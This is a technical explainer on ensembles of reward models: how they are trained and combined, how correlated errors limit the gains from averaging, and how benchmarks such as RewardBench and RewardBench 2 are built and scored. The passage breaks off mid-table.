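# Ensembles of reward models and their evaluation on reward benchmarks

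## Reward models and the ways of combining them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives a score meant to track how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use its scores in place of human judgements, to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model further. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, called its members, usually by taking the mean. The main questions are whether the combined score is more reliable than a single model's score and how to test this.

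A single reward model's score is unreliable because training the same model again can produce a different score. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one answer to the question of who created Superman. They attribute this partly to the size of preference datasets, which typically contain hundreds of thousands of pairs and are far smaller than a language model's own training text, and partly to the randomness of training. Paul Christiano and colleagues already averaged the rewards of several models in the 2017 work that launched reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues recount in *WARM* (2024).

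### Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and accuracy

The training data consist of trios: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, and fit that number to the data through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In this model the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

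$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average, over all pairs in the data, of the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the chosen response is "Canberra" and the rejected one is "Sydney". If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that a rater prefers "Canberra" is 0.69, and the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training to reduce the loss raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

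Accuracy is the share of test items on which the response labelled better gets the highest score. The Canberra pair counts as one correct item, and it would still count if the scores were 0.41 and 0.40. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for RewardBench, a public test of reward models on which random guessing gives 50%. Other tests have more than two responses per item. *RMGAP* (2026) reports a stricter accuracy for such items, in which the preferred response must outscore every alternative. With four candidates, random guessing gives 25%, so an accuracy means little without the number of responses per item. Papers also treat ties differently. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts a tie as an error, while Ramé and colleagues count it as correct.

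Ties are rare with trained reward models, whose scores are real numbers, but common with judges, which are general language models prompted to rate or compare responses in place of a trained reward model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, distinguishes pointwise scoring, in which each response gets its own score, from pairwise scoring, in which the model picks the better of two responses. A pairwise judge may give no score, which limits how it can be combined with others.

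### Best-of-N, the KL penalty and overoptimisation

A developer can put a reward model to work without any further training. In best-of-N, the language model samples $N$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward score. The larger $N$ is, the harder the selection presses on the score. Researchers measure this pressure as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here between the answers before and after selection. For best-of-N they use the formula

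$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives about 1.8 for $N = 16$ and about 8.4 for $N = 12{,}500$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as the exact divergence; Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treat it as an upper bound.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model being trained, which the literature calls the policy $\pi$, writes answers, receives rewards, and shifts towards answers that score well. Left alone it can drift a long way from its starting point $\pi_0$, into text unlike anything in the preference data. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

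$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of drift. The penalty limits how far errors in the reward model can carry the policy, but as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it does nothing to correct them, and it also holds the policy back where the reward is right.

Overoptimisation is pushing up reward scores until the true quality of responses stops improving or gets worse. It happens because a reward model only approximates human preference, so searching for high scores finds responses that the model overrates as well as good ones.

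How far a policy can usefully be optimised against a reward model depends on the model's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a bound for a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. The gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Because the logarithm grows slowly, ten times as much data raises this limit only slightly. Ensembles are attractive because they may get more out of the same data.

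### What can differ between members

An ensemble of identical copies would return the same score as one of them, so the members must differ. The easiest way to vary them is to change the fine-tuning seed, the random number that sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built five-member ensembles this way. Ramé and colleagues also vary the learning rate and dropout slightly, and start members from different checkpoints of one earlier training run.

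Reward models differ more deeply when their base models were pretrained with different random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they saw. Fine-tuning each model five times with different seeds gave 25 reward models for every task and size, which could be combined into ensembles that varied either the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed. Few groups can repeat this with large models, since each new pretraining seed requires a full pretraining run.

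Each member can also be trained on its own random resample of the preference data, but it then learns from fewer distinct examples. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data raised each member's error. Members can also start from different base models, made by different companies from different text. Judges can differ in their prompts alone. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) combines four ways of getting a verdict from the same small language model, including rating one response, comparing two, and ranking a list.

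### Where the combining happens

The simplest method, prediction averaging, runs every member and takes the mean of their scores. The computing resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of members. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate that $k$ separate reward models need $k(M+L)$ parameters in memory, where $M$ is the number of parameters in the language model and $L$ the number in the output layer. They worked with models of 7 billion parameters, so an ensemble of three would need about 21 billion, which they could not fit into their reinforcement-learning runs.

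A shared-backbone ensemble needs far fewer parameters than separate reward models because it places several small scoring heads or adapters on one common language model. With heads alone, the parameter count falls to $M + kL$, barely more than that of a single reward model. However, all the heads receive the same internal representation of the text, which limits how much their scores can differ. Giving each member its own adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that slightly adjusts the common model, restores some of the variety. The count is then $M + kL + kA$, where $A$ is the size of an adapter.

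Weight averaging goes further and averages the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one model, which is then run once:

$$\phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a useless model, but Ramé and colleagues rely on a regularity called linear mode connectivity: for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the accuracy of the averaged model is at least the average of the separate accuracies. This property fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same initial values. Weight averaging therefore can't combine reward models with different pretraining seeds or base models. It also produces only one score, which doesn't show how much the individual models would have disagreed.

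Judges are combined through their outputs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has a judge score each response from 1 to 10 in whole numbers on several independent calls, then takes the mean. Averaging also breaks many of the ties that whole-number scores produce. When judges only pick a winner, voting is the natural way to combine their choices.

### The combining rules

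Suppose three members have scored two responses, A and B, to the same prompt.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| Response B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Write $r_i$ for the score from member $i$, $k$ for the number of members and $\bar r$ for the mean. The common rules then give these results:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 3 | 2 | A |
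| Median | middle value of the $r_i$ | 2 | 3 | B |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −1 | 0 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation, $\beta = 1$ | $\bar r - \beta\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$ | −1.58 | 0.27 | B |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$ | −4 | 1 | B |
| Majority vote | number of members that score the response higher | 2 | 1 | A |

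A wins on the mean because member 3 gave it an 8; with a score of 5 or less from that member, it would not have led. Coste and colleagues, who tested the mean against more cautious rules, object that one member that badly overrates a response can dominate the mean. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it ignores every score except the lowest. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the mean is a compromise that penalizes a response when the members' scores for it are spread out. The size of the penalty has to be tuned. In this example, the standard-deviation rule switches from A to B once $\beta$ passes 0.35, and the variance rule does so once $\lambda$ passes 0.083.

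The median and the majority vote both limit the effect of an extreme score, but they give different results here. A vote counts only which response each member scores higher, not by how much, so member 2's narrow preference for A counts as much as member 1's wide preference for B. The median uses the size of the scores but takes the middle score for each response separately, so the two middle scores can come from different members. The table doesn't show which response is better. Member 3 may be wrong, or it may be the only member to detect a real merit in A.

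Rules that compare scores across members can change their choice when a constant is added to one member's scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences, so adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt leaves its loss and accuracy unchanged. For example, adding 5 to both of member 1's scores makes them 4 and 8. The mean still favours A by one point and the vote is still two to one, but the median, the minimum and both penalised rules switch from B to A, even though member 1 still favours B by the same margin. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the median and minimum are meaningless unless something fixes the constant, and add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Gao and colleagues instead recentre each reward model so that the starting model's answers have an average score of zero, which removes a constant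 common to all prompts but not one that varies from prompt to prompt.

### What "reliable" can mean

An ensemble can be more reliable than a single reward model in the sense that it is right more often on a fixed test. Accuracy measures this on pairs collected and labelled beforehand.

An ensemble can also give better estimates of its own uncertainty. Doubling every score does not change accuracy, but in the Canberra example it would raise the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83, and at most one of those probabilities can match how often raters agree in such cases. *RewardUQ* therefore measures calibration separately. It sorts predictions into bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of pairs that had the predicted outcome, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. It also uses the spread of the members' scores to put an interval around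 each response's score, and counts a preference as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. In the table above, one standard deviation either side of the mean gives −1.58 to 7.58 for A and 0.27 to 3.73 for B. These intervals overlap, so the ensemble's preference for A would count as unconfident.

Finally, an ensemble can be harder to exploit under optimisation. To test this, researchers select answers or train a policy using the ensemble's score, then measure the true quality of the results with human raters or with a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for the raters. Accuracy is a poor guide to how reward models behave under optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, and the standard deviation of accuracy within each set never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. Yet on summarisation and general assistance, two models with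 different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

Accounting for uncertainty in reward estimates can help a policy avoid exploiting their errors. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a choice among three options, the worst of which has a high but very uncertain estimated reward. A policy that ignores the uncertainty does worse than random choice in 39% of cases, compared with under 1% for a policy that accounts for it. But the simulated errors average zero, and the cautious policy is given their typical size. A real ensemble has to infer that size from the disagreement among its members, which is small when they all make the same mistake.

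## What theory says averaging can and cannot correct

Averaging reduces errors that differ between members but not errors that they all share. An ensemble's gain over a single reward model therefore depends on how correlated its members' errors are.

### The variance of an averaged error

Let $J$ be the number of members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, split the score that member $j$ gives to response $y$ into three parts:

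$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response. The prompt offset $b_j(x)$ is a constant that member $j$ adds to its score for every response to that prompt, so it can't change which response wins. The error $e_j$ varies from response to response. It averages zero over the responses the language model might write, because the offset includes the member's average error on that prompt. A bias towards long answers can change which response wins, so it is part of $e_j$.

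Suppose that every member's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the $J$ separate variances plus the covariances of all $J(J-1)$ ordered pairs of members, so the mean error $\bar e$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\big[J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

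As the ensemble grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises towards $\rho\sigma^2$, the shared error that averaging cannot remove. With $\rho = 0$, ten members cut the variance to a tenth of its original size. With $\rho = 0.6$, they cut it only to 0.64 of its original size, and no number of members can bring it below 0.6.

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the effective number of members, which is the number of independent members that would reduce the variance as much:

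$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of $n$ reward models have equal variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$, averaging the models reduces variance as much as averaging $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. This effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.6$, four members are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.66. Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1960s for samples of people who resemble one another.

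Adding a member can make the average worse. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) gives the example of two independent models joined by a third that is a copy of the first. If each model has variance 1, the average of the first two has variance $1/2$. Adding the copy raises the variance to $5/9$, because the first model's error now counts twice.

### From variance to accuracy

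Accuracy depends on the margin, the difference between a member's scores for the two responses in a pair, which cancels the prompt offset. Suppose the better response has a true margin of 1, and each member's error in the margin follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single member is right when its margin is positive, which happens 84% of the time. For an ensemble, the probability is $\Phi(1/s)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the mean error and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

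| Members | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, $\rho = 0.6$ | Effective number, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 1.43 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% | 1.56 |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 1.67 |

An ensemble of four independent members gains almost 14 percentage points over a single member. If the members' errors are correlated, the gain is only about 4 points, and adding any number of further members would raise it by less than 2 more.

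Each member's error can be split into a shared part with variance 0.6 and a private part with variance 0.4. Averaging over an unlimited number of members cancels the private parts and leaves the true margin plus the shared error. That sum is positive for 90% of pairs, which sets the ceiling. On the other 10%, the shared error outweighs the true margin, so the average favours the worse response.

### Pairs on which the members lean the wrong way

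Averaging lowers accuracy on pairs where a shared error has made the expected margin negative, because it moves the score closer to that margin. If the expected margin is −0.3 and each member's remaining error is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a single member ranks the pair correctly 38% of the time. The average of four members is correct 27% of the time, and the figure falls towards zero as more members are added.

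Mattei and Garreau prove a general version of this for independent members trained in the same way. Under some regularity conditions, once an ensemble is large enough, adding members raises its accuracy on items where its limiting prediction is right and lowers it on items where that prediction is wrong. In their example, neural networks told melanomas from benign skin lesions. Accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear trend as the ensemble grew, because accuracy rose on some images and fell on others.

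Accuracy can fall as members join an ensemble, but Mattei and Garreau also show that expected loss never rises if the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss at an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. The members need only be interchangeable, in the sense that their order carries no information. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the margin, so the result covers reward models. In the example above, the expected loss falls from about 0.97 with one member to 0.88 with four, while accuracy drops from 38% to 27%. The ensemble makes fewer confident mistakes, so its probabilities for a pair can improve even as it picks the wrong response more often.

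The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member. It does not promise an improvement on the best one.

Voting follows the same pattern, since a majority vote between two responses is an average of zeros and ones with a cut-off at one half. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested voting on ordinary questions by sampling up to 30 answers from each of 13 open-weight models. On grade-school mathematics, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of thirty was right on 54.4% of questions. Voting closed almost none of that gap, because it picks the model's most common answer whether or not that answer is correct.

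They also asked ten of the models for rough numerical estimates, where averaging ought to do well. If the members have a common bias $b$, the mean squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}} \;\longrightarrow\; b^2 + \rho\sigma^2$$

as members are added. Biases that all of a model's samples shared on a given question made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Repeated samples from one model are about as similar as members can be, so these figures mark an unfavourable extreme. Reward models with different training should do better, though how much better is an empirical matter.

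### The scale problem

The variance formula assumes that all members score on a common scale. Models can be accurate without sharing a scale, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change its accuracy. But it does give the model ten times as much influence on an average.

Consider two reward models with independent errors. On a typical pair, model 1 has a true margin of 1 and an error with standard deviation 1, so it is right 84% of the time. Model 2 uses a wider scale and is less accurate: its true margin is 10 and its error has standard deviation 20, which makes it right 69% of the time. Four ways of using them give these results:

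| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | 71% |
| Divide model 2's scores by 10, then average | 81% |
| Use model 1 alone | 84% |
| Divide model 2's scores by 10, then weight model 1 four times as heavily | 87% |

The raw average is almost a copy of model 2. Putting both models on one scale recovers most of the loss, but equal weights still give the noisier model too much weight. In this example, the best weights are inversely proportional to each model's error variance. When errors are correlated, the best weights depend on the full covariance matrix, which must be estimated from labelled data. In their tests on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found no weighting rule that clearly beat the plain mean.

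The problem also arises when developers combine rewards during training. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a system that adds a reward between 0 and 1 to another on a different scale. Without adjustment, the second reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and the resulting model performed worse.

#### Standardising and its limits

The usual remedy is to subtract each member's average score and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on held-out data. *CSPF* (2026) uses an average of normalised scores as its standard ensemble baseline, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes normalising across reward models as common practice. Standardising gives every member the same total spread, but that spread includes noise as well as real differences in quality, so two members with equal spread can still respond very differently to quality.

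Standardising over all prompts at once, like recentring, does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. *DARC* (2026) therefore standardises each member's scores separately for each prompt, across all candidate responses. This suits best-of-N, where all the candidates are available, but the system must collect every candidate before it can give any of them a final score. *GDPO* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by normalising each reward within a group of answers before adding the rewards.

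Dividing by the spread can do harm when the candidates are about equally good. A member's scores then differ mainly because of noise, and the division makes that noise as large as a real difference on another prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that training went better without the division when rewards were noisy and tightly clustered. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

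Removing prompt offsets can also discard information when responses to different prompts are compared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, as a developer might when filtering training data. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in the pool had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this.

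#### Calibrating on labelled data

A more direct remedy is to use held-out labels to fit a curve that turns each member's scores into a common outcome, such as the probability that a rater approves of the response. Afrin and Shihab recommend this where equal steps in a member's score don't represent equal steps in quality. They caution that converting scores to ranks is not enough to justify adding them.

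The offset becomes a problem again when scores are passed through a curve, because it moves both scores in a pair to another part of the curve, where the same difference may count for more or less. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single responses avoid this problem, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers can combine them without such an adjustment. A calibration curve that is right on average may still be wrong for a particular task or range of scores.

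### What disagreement measures

Several combining rules treat disagreement among members about a response as a warning. Afrin and Shihab work out which part of the error this disagreement reflects. They measure the disagreement $D$ by the variance of the members' scores, which is also what the mean-minus-variance rule penalises.

The variance depends only on how far each score lies from the mean. Subtracting the mean removes the true quality $q$, because every member's score contains it. For the same reason it removes any error that all the members share. Only the differences between their offsets and between their private errors remain. If the offsets are equal, the expected disagreement is

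$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error sum to $\sigma^2$, the error variance of one member. The expected disagreement therefore equals the reduction in error variance from averaging. For four members with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, averaging lowers the variance from 1 to 0.70, and the expected disagreement is 0.30.

An ensemble whose members disagree more can be more reliable. Four members whose errors have variance 1 and pairwise correlation $\rho = 0.9$ have an expected disagreement of 0.075 and a mean-error variance of 0.925. If their errors are independent instead, expected disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.75, but mean-error variance falls to 0.25. Disagreement is a better guide when $\rho$ stays constant and only the size of the errors changes from response to response, because disagreement and mean-error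 variance then rise together. A rule that penalises disagreement implicitly assumes that they do.

Unequal offsets between reward models add to their disagreement without affecting which response the mean selects. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports results from ten reward models, trained under identical conditions, that scored the pairs in RewardBench from 1 to 20. Across the benchmark's four sections, the median variance of their scores for the accepted response ranged from 3.81 to 5.14. The variance of the difference between the accepted and rejected scores averaged 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. If the models' deviations on the two responses had been unrelated, the variance of the difference would have been about twice that of a single score. Much of the spread in raw scores must therefore have come from something common to both responses, such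 as an offset.

The spread of scores in a shared-backbone ensemble also cannot show what the common representation leaves out. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines this in robotics, using five prediction heads on one recurrent network. Replacing this shared network with five separately trained ones improved the ratio of actual error to spread by a factor of two at the longest horizon. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

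### Why finding shared error takes outside evidence

Suppose three ensemble members all score response A at 3 and response B at 1. A may really be worth 3 and B 1. But both could also be worth 2, if every member overrates A by 1 for its confident tone and underrates B by 1 for its hesitant tone. Both cases produce the same scores, with no disagreement among the members.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a proof. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

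$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

The two changes cancel, so each score stays the same. The errors still average zero, but the shared error has changed by $h$. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two versions, however many members or responses there are. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as verified answers or human ratings, or an assumption about the form of the shared errors.

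Researchers often use a stronger reward model as that evidence, but its own errors distort the result. If the reference has an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, subtracting its scores puts that same error into every member's estimated error. This adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance, which makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a true correlation of 0.5 and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, the estimated correlation is 0.67. The members' disagreement with each other doesn't depend on the reference, so it can't reveal the distortion.

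Using two references can fix this if their errors are unrelated. The researcher measures the members' errors against each reference and takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels out the references' errors. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. One reference with $\tau^2 = 1$ gave an estimate of 1.626, and two gave 0.623. The simulated references were independent by construction, but two language models used as references may well share errors with each other and with the ensemble.

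### How selection favours the error that remains

If best-of-N selects candidate $i$, its score exceeds its true quality by the ensemble's average offset $\bar b$ plus the ensemble's mean error $z_i$ on that candidate. This error can't be larger than the largest error among the $N$ candidates, so how fast the overestimate can grow with $N$ depends on how fast that maximum grows.

Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with some variance $v$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_i} \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. For positive $\lambda$, the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all the errors, so

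$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\lambda z_i}\Big] \;\le\; N e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \;\le\; \frac{\log N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log N / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log N}$. The square root of the logarithm comes from how fast a normal tail thins out. An error of size $t$ has probability roughly $e^{-t^2/2v}$, and the largest of $N$ draws likely has probability about $1/N$.

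The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. With $v = 0.70$, it is 1.97 for 16 candidates and 2.79 for 256. Averaging lowers $v$, which allows a search over more candidates at the same risk. One member with $v = 1$ reaches a bound of 2.35 at 16 candidates. Four members with correlation $\rho = 0.6$ reach the same bound at about 52 candidates, and an unlimited number of members with that correlation reach it at about 102. Four independent members would reach it at 65,536.

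A similar argument bounds regret, the difference in true quality between the best candidate and the selected one. The selected response can outscore a better one only if its error is larger by at least the difference in quality, so expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log N}$. The offset cancels because it is the same for every candidate.

These are upper limits, and typical losses are much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed quality and errors. The ensemble overstated the selected response's quality by at most 56% of the bound, and regret was at most 12% of its bound.

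The normal case also shows that responses need not get worse as the error grows. If true quality has variance 1 and the errors are independent of it, a fixed share of the selected response's score advantage, $1/(1+v)$, reflects true quality. This share is 50% for one member with $v = 1$ and 59% for the four correlated members. With 16 candidates, the selected response is on average 1.25 units better than a random one with a single member, 1.35 with the four correlated members, and 1.58 with four members whose errors are independent. Adding candidates raises both the error and the true quality of the selected response, so true quality can fall only if one of the assumptions fails.

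### Where the assumptions can fail

The assumption about the tails of the error distribution matters most for averaging itself, but it also affects selection. Mattei and Garreau give the example of errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no finite variance. The average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging does not reduce the error. For selection, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when errors have light tails, selecting for ever higher scores can raise true quality without limit. When errors have heavy tails, higher scores may not bring higher true quality, even with a KL penalty.

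Such tails are hard to measure with ordinary test data because extreme errors rarely turn up in a sample. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model on both sampled text and token sequences found by searching directly for high reward. Clipping scores to a fixed range rules out unlimited errors. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound for clipped scores that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. With 80 labelled pairs, the bound was too wide to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

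A member's errors on a prompt average zero partly by definition, because the offset absorbs its average error on that prompt. The member can still be biased on individual responses. For example, it can overrate every answer with bullet points and underrate every answer without them, and its errors can still average zero. The average also depends on which responses the language model writes, and reinforcement learning changes that. If the policy learns to use bullet points in every answer, the member will overrate every answer.

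The guarantees for best-of-N therefore assume a fixed source of candidates. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred and sub-Gaussian given the search history. Repeated training of a policy can break this condition by shifting its answers to ones on which the members are no longer calibrated. The correlation between members can also change. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarisation policy, their reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its answers, especially under a weak KL penalty, so an estimate of $\rho$ from the starting model's answers may not hold for the trained policy's.

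## How reward benchmarks are built and what their averages measure

A benchmark provides outside evidence of a reward model's errors because its builders have already decided which response to each prompt is better. This evidence is only as reliable as their decisions. The final score also depends on how the builders combine the results from thousands of comparisons into one number.

### RewardBench

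The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench in March 2024. Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), introduced a leaderboard with more than 30 reward models. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts, mostly from existing test sets, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

| Section | Prompts | Sources | Chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT Bench | A strong model's answer against a weaker model's, or a highly rated answer against a poorly rated one |
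| Chat Hard | 456 | MT Bench, LLMBar | Two answers with similar ratings, or a sound answer against a polished one that misses the request |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, the institute's own refusal data | A refusal against harmful text or, for harmless prompts with alarming words, an answer against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K, HumanEvalPack | A human solution against a faulty model solution (447 maths pairs), or correct code against code with a bug (984 pairs) |

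The pairs vary widely in difficulty. The easiest Chat pairs compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, while many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. In the maths pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the faulty one, so a reward model might pick the correct solution by recognising human writing, without checking the steps.

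A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds about 17,200 pairs from four older test sets. Annotators often disagreed about such pairs, which limits accuracy on some of these sets to between 60% and 70%. Lambert and colleagues gave the section half the weight of the others because of this noise and because its tasks are loosely defined:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + \tfrac12\,\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

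Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every prompt counts equally. Reasoning weights maths and code equally but has fewer maths prompts, so each maths prompt counts 2.2 times as much as a code prompt. Prior Sets weights its four test sets equally, regardless of size. Because the sections also differ in size, one Chat prompt affects the final score 5.5 times as much as one code prompt.

ArmoRM, the top model in the 2024 paper, scored 89.0 by this formula, but its mean over the four main sections was 90.8. Some models on the leaderboard had no Prior Sets results, so their scores covered only the other sections. In *Separate Scores*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, Haoxiang-Wang objected that this favoured those models, since models usually score lower on Prior Sets. ArmoRM ranked below a 70-billion-parameter model whose four-section score was 89.0. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues,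 2026) reported a plain mean of the four sections, so its scores are not comparable with the 2024 paper's.

The published Safety scores don't follow from the published counts. The paper lists 154 XSTest prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. Weighted by those counts, ArmoRM's accuracies on the Safety subsets average 90.5%, but the paper gives 92.2%. Swapping the two counts gives 92.2% and also reproduces the published scores of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and UltraRM-13B. Either the table of counts or the scoring has the two reversed.

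A Safety average depends heavily on how it weights dangerous and harmless prompts, which affects rankings because some models do well on only one kind. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal on 93% of one set of dangerous prompts, but preferred the answer on only 42% of the harmless XSTest prompts. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal on only 18% of the same dangerous prompts, but preferred the answer on 95% of the harmless ones.

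Scores rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B led the leaderboard at launch and scored 81.4 in the later paper, well behind ArmoRM. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B then reached 95.0, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Scores this high left little room to tell strong models apart.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

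| Domain | Prompts | How the builders labelled the responses | Effect of one prompt on the score (points) |
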